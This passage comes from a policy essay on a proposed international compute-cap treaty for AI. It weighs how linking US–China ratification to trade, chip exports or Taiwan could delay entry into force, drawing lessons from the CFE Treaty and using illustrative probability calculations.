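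Other links appear mainly in observers' remarks. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American officials said it would focus on carrying out the 2025 trade deal and that Trump would not raise a spying scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, who expected the scandal to "be in the room" even if nobody discussed semiconductors. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that the two governments might start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chip controls, and that early results could build trust. A government can follow the order Chen suggested without making AI talks conditional on Chinese soybean purchases.

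### A draft treaty with a compute cap

One detailed plan for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full example treaty with commentary.

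The treaty would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps usually used to measure computing power. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ operations. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make the cap ineffective.

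The United States and China would have to join the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Scher and colleagues want every other country to join eventually. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

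The draft refers to its own entry into force but sets no rule for it, such as the number of ratifications needed to bring the limits into effect. Its last two articles cover revision, withdrawal and duration. The system could hardly start without the United States and China, because it depends on their inspectors. Negotiators would have to choose whether the two countries start alone or wait for twenty others.

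The proposed cap does not depend on a settlement over Taiwan, tariffs or rare earths. Taiwan still matters because it makes most of the world's AI chips. The suggested solution is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would let Beijing and Washington leave their disagreement over the island's status unresolved, much like the "status-neutral" approach that American experts recommended for Georgia in 2010. The arrangement would suit inspections but would not help if China demanded an end to arms sales to Taiwan.

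The plan does put other pressure on countries that stay out or break the rules. Members would not export AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Against a state that seemed to be building superintelligence, they could escalate from trade restrictions and visa bans to sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. New members could receive access to AI infrastructure. These measures link AI to trade and security as incentives to join and obey, but they do not delay the cap for countries that are ready to accept it.

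Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they describe a possible series of stages. A joint declaration and secure communication channels would come first, followed by confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits. The incident channel agreed in September falls in the early stages.

In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a much shorter proposal. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They did not specify which states would have to agree. Both conditions for lifting the ban are about AI, so a government could accept them and still refuse to begin the ban until it got what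 it wanted on trade.

### Where the European case is a poor guide

NATO could wait for Russia without losing its inspections because the original CFE Treaty stayed in force. Governments waiting for a compute cap would have no older treaty to rely on. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel do not limit what either country builds or allow anyone to inspect a data centre. Waiting would be more dangerous than it was in Europe. The danger might persuade a government to drop a weak condition, but it might also encourage its rival to hold out for better terms.

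Ratifying the draft AI treaty would also require bigger changes than ratifying the Adapted CFE Treaty would have. NATO's members were far below their CFE caps, whereas the draft AI treaty sets its cap below the amount of computation companies had already used in training by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A government that ratified would have to stop projects its companies wanted to pursue, so it might welcome an outside dispute as an excuse for delay. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether it was delaying because of the dispute or because it disliked the cap.

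Tanks changed little between 1999 and 2007, but AI training changes quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued while ratification was delayed, then after one year a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations could match one that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations at signing. After two years it could match a run nine times the cap, and after five years a run 243 times the cap. A run within the cap could match DeepSeek-R1's original training after about fifteen months.

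If a compute cap took almost two years to enter into force, as the original CFE Treaty did, better methods would by then allow far more capable systems under the cap than its negotiators had intended. The draft would let a technical body lower the cap as methods improved, but only once the treaty was operating.

Delay would also make the cap harder to accept. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest projects would use 16 to 25 times as much computing power after two years. The same cap would then permit more dangerous systems and require companies to give up larger investments.

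Governments also could not easily monitor an unratified cap on AI in the way that Washington and Moscow monitored SALT II, by counting launchers from space. Satellites can find data centres with more than 10,000 H100-class chips by their size, electricity supply and heat, but the images do not show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, so a cap based on political promises would need a separate agreement on inspections.

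### What carries over

An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a compute cap as a treaty, as Clinton did for the Flank Document in 1997. Senators would have more reason to bargain over a treaty that closed large AI projects than they had over the Flank Document's modest changes. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

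Some possible conditions would concern the same thing the agreement capped, as Russia's 1999 promise to remove armoured vehicles from Georgia did. Chip export controls would relate to a compute cap in much the same way, since they help determine how much computing power China has. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence. If both countries accepted equal limits on training, China could reasonably ask why the United States still needed to withhold better chips. Before selling China more chips, the United States could reasonably ask where the existing ones were.

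Negotiators would probably have to settle those two questions in the treaty or alongside it. Rare earths are less closely related to a limit on training, and tariffs on farm goods are not related at all. Taiwan involves both related and unrelated issues, because its chip factories would matter to any system for tracking chips, while American arms sales to the island would not.

A condition can also lose its connection with a treaty over time, as NATO's condition about Moldova did once Russia had removed its heavy weapons from the country. A condition about chip exports could likewise lose its connection with an AI agreement if China made enough good chips of its own. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

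### Thirty ratifications: an example with invented numbers

Suppose that 30 states sign a compute cap that needs ratification by all of them to enter into force, and that each will ratify with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the treaty enters into force is then only 0.98^30, or about 0.55. To raise it to 0.9, each state's probability of ratifying would have to be above 0.996.

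Other rules for entry into force give very different results:

| Rule | Probability of entry into force |
|---|---|
| All 30 states must ratify | 0.55 |
| Any 28 must ratify | 0.98 |
| 28 must ratify, including two named states | 0.94 |
| All 30 must ratify, and two of them have only an even chance of doing so | 0.14 |

The figure for any 28 states is the sum of the chances that none, one or two fail to ratify (0.55, 0.33 and 0.10). The last row is closest to the Adapted Treaty, where Georgia and Moldova each had a strong reason to hold out.

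The calculation does not account for governments watching one another, as NATO's members did when they all waited together. If the other 29 states copied one leading country, the chance of unanimity would rise to 0.98. The calculation also leaves out delay, and a treaty that enters into force ten years late may be useless. Finally, a state's willingness to ratify can change as others ratify. The last state knows that everybody is waiting for it and may ask for something in return.

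### The price of a tie: a second example

A government that links a treaty to another dispute risks losing the treaty in the hope of both getting the treaty and settling the dispute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it values a compute cap at 10 and settling a side dispute at 4. If it pursues them separately, it has a 0.8 chance of getting the cap and a 0.2 chance of settling the dispute. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8.

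Now the government ties them, so that it gets either both, worth 14, or neither. The tie is better only if the chance of getting both is above 8.8 ÷ 14, or about 0.63. If the tie changed nobody's behaviour and the two outcomes were independent, that chance would be only 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The tie therefore has to make the other side much more willing to settle the dispute, without making it much less willing to accept the cap.

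Delay makes the test harder to pass. If the side dispute takes so long that the cap's value falls from 10 to 6, success is worth only 10 in total, and the tie is justified only if the probability of success is above 0.88. If the cap's value falls below 4.8, even certain success would not justify the wait. A government worried about fast-moving AI could not ignore this problem for years, as NATO could.

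Real linkages are rarely all-or-nothing. Russia partly met NATO's condition, and Gorbachev dropped his own condition to get the INF Treaty. The example assigns no value to partial success and assumes no one can drop the linkage. It also leaves out the effect on a government's reputation, which may suffer if the government overlooks a broken promise or adds conditions after signing.

### The case for linkage

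Linkage gives a government the most leverage when the other side wants the agreement soon, as Russia did on the eve of the Istanbul summit. A similar moment could come just before the United States and China signed a compute cap. China might then get a clear promise on chip exports, or the United States might get a list of Chinese data centres. Either would be harder to obtain after the signing, when the other side could be offered only a distant vote on ratification.

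Tying the two matters together may also win votes at home. The example gave the cap a 0.8 chance on its own, but that chance would be lower, say 0.5, if many senators would reject a cap that did nothing about Chinese cyberattacks. Pursuing the two matters separately would then be worth 5.8, and a tie would need to succeed only 41 per cent of the time to match that. In 1997, the Clinton administration might have failed to win two-thirds of the Senate for the Flank Document without the conditions that senators attached.

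Smaller states can have the strongest reason to insist on a tie, because they may care more about the side dispute than about the treaty. With the original probabilities, a country that values the treaty at 1 and the settlement at 10 can expect 2.8 if the two matters stay separate. A tie with a 0.4 chance of success is worth 4.4 to it, so it prefers the tie. The government in the earlier example would get 5.6 from the same tie instead of 8.8, so it would want to drop the condition.

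Moldova and the allies who wanted to ratify the Adapted Treaty quickly differed in roughly this way, and the same difference may reappear in AI negotiations. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could amend the text for every party by agreeing between themselves. A smaller country could recommend changes but not block them. Its best chance of securing promised access to AI infrastructure, or protection from pressure by a larger neighbour, might be to demand it before joining.

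### Drafting choices and their costs

Requiring unanimous ratification is the easiest danger to avoid. The parties could let a compute cap take effect once the United States, China and some number of other states with large data centres had ratified it. If Scher and colleagues are right that other competitors are a couple of years behind, the first members would have about that long to bring them in. But states that stayed out could attract the companies and researchers that the members were restricting, and small countries would lose the veto that protected Georgia and Moldova. The list of states whose ratification is required must also be short. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

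In 2010, American experts suggested applying the Adapted Treaty provisionally. Doing the same with an AI agreement would deal directly with delays in ratification. The United States and China could observe a compute cap for a year while their legislatures considered it, then renew the arrangement or let it lapse. The Senate might object that the president was avoiding its vote.

A trial period would also expose secrets. Under the draft treaty, a state would have to give the technical body all the code and data for a monitored training run before the run began. If the trial ended without ratification, inspectors would still know what they had learned. A trial would be safer if it began with a limit on the size of training runs and a count of chips, and left the inspection of code until later.

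With matched steps, as in NATO's parallel actions package, neither side would have to act first. In an AI agreement, the United States might license a batch of chips once China had put an equal number of its existing chips under monitoring, and they could then repeat the exchange. Each step would give both governments something even if the process later stopped.

The process could stop at any step, as the ammunition trains in Transnistria did, and by then one side might have what it most wanted. Exported chips are especially hard to take back. Scher and colleagues mention a technical remedy, building chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They left it out of their draft and doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined state.

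The parties need to agree on who decides whether a state has met any condition they set. The experts who visited Gudauta in 2002 had no mandate to decide whether Russia had met its commitment there. For a compute cap, the parties could name a technical body to certify a specific fact, such as whether a listed group of chips had arrived at a monitored site by a certain date. The draft treaty provides such a body but leaves findings of violation to the Executive Council, where the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

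A government can satisfy the wording of a precise test and still defeat its purpose. Precision may also prevent an agreement that a vague phrase like Porto's "necessary conditions" would allow. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to let an outside judge decide whether it has behaved properly over Taiwan. If nobody can judge whether a condition has been met, that is a good reason to leave it out of the treaty.

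NATO never set an expiry date for its condition, so it never had to review whether the policy still worked. The parties to a compute cap could agree that any condition on ratification expires after a year unless the government that set it publicly renews it. If the condition expired, that government would have to submit the treaty to its legislature, which could still reject it. Deadlines focus attention, as the one for the Flank Document did in 1997, but a country that has not kept its promise may wait for the condition to expire. A short period suits AI because capability grows so quickly, though it also makes waiting easier.

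The parties could instead put the side dispute in a separate agreement with its own dates and rewards. Russia and Georgia did this for the bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki in 2006, and Russia left both early. But Georgia had leverage because it could obstruct the troops there. A weaker country without such leverage might find that its larger partners lost interest in the side agreement once they had their cap.

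The United States and China already keep their trade truce and their AI talks formally separate. A missed trade deadline therefore doesn't automatically end the AI talks, but either government can still leave them. China suspended the arms-control talks in 2024 without needing a linkage clause.
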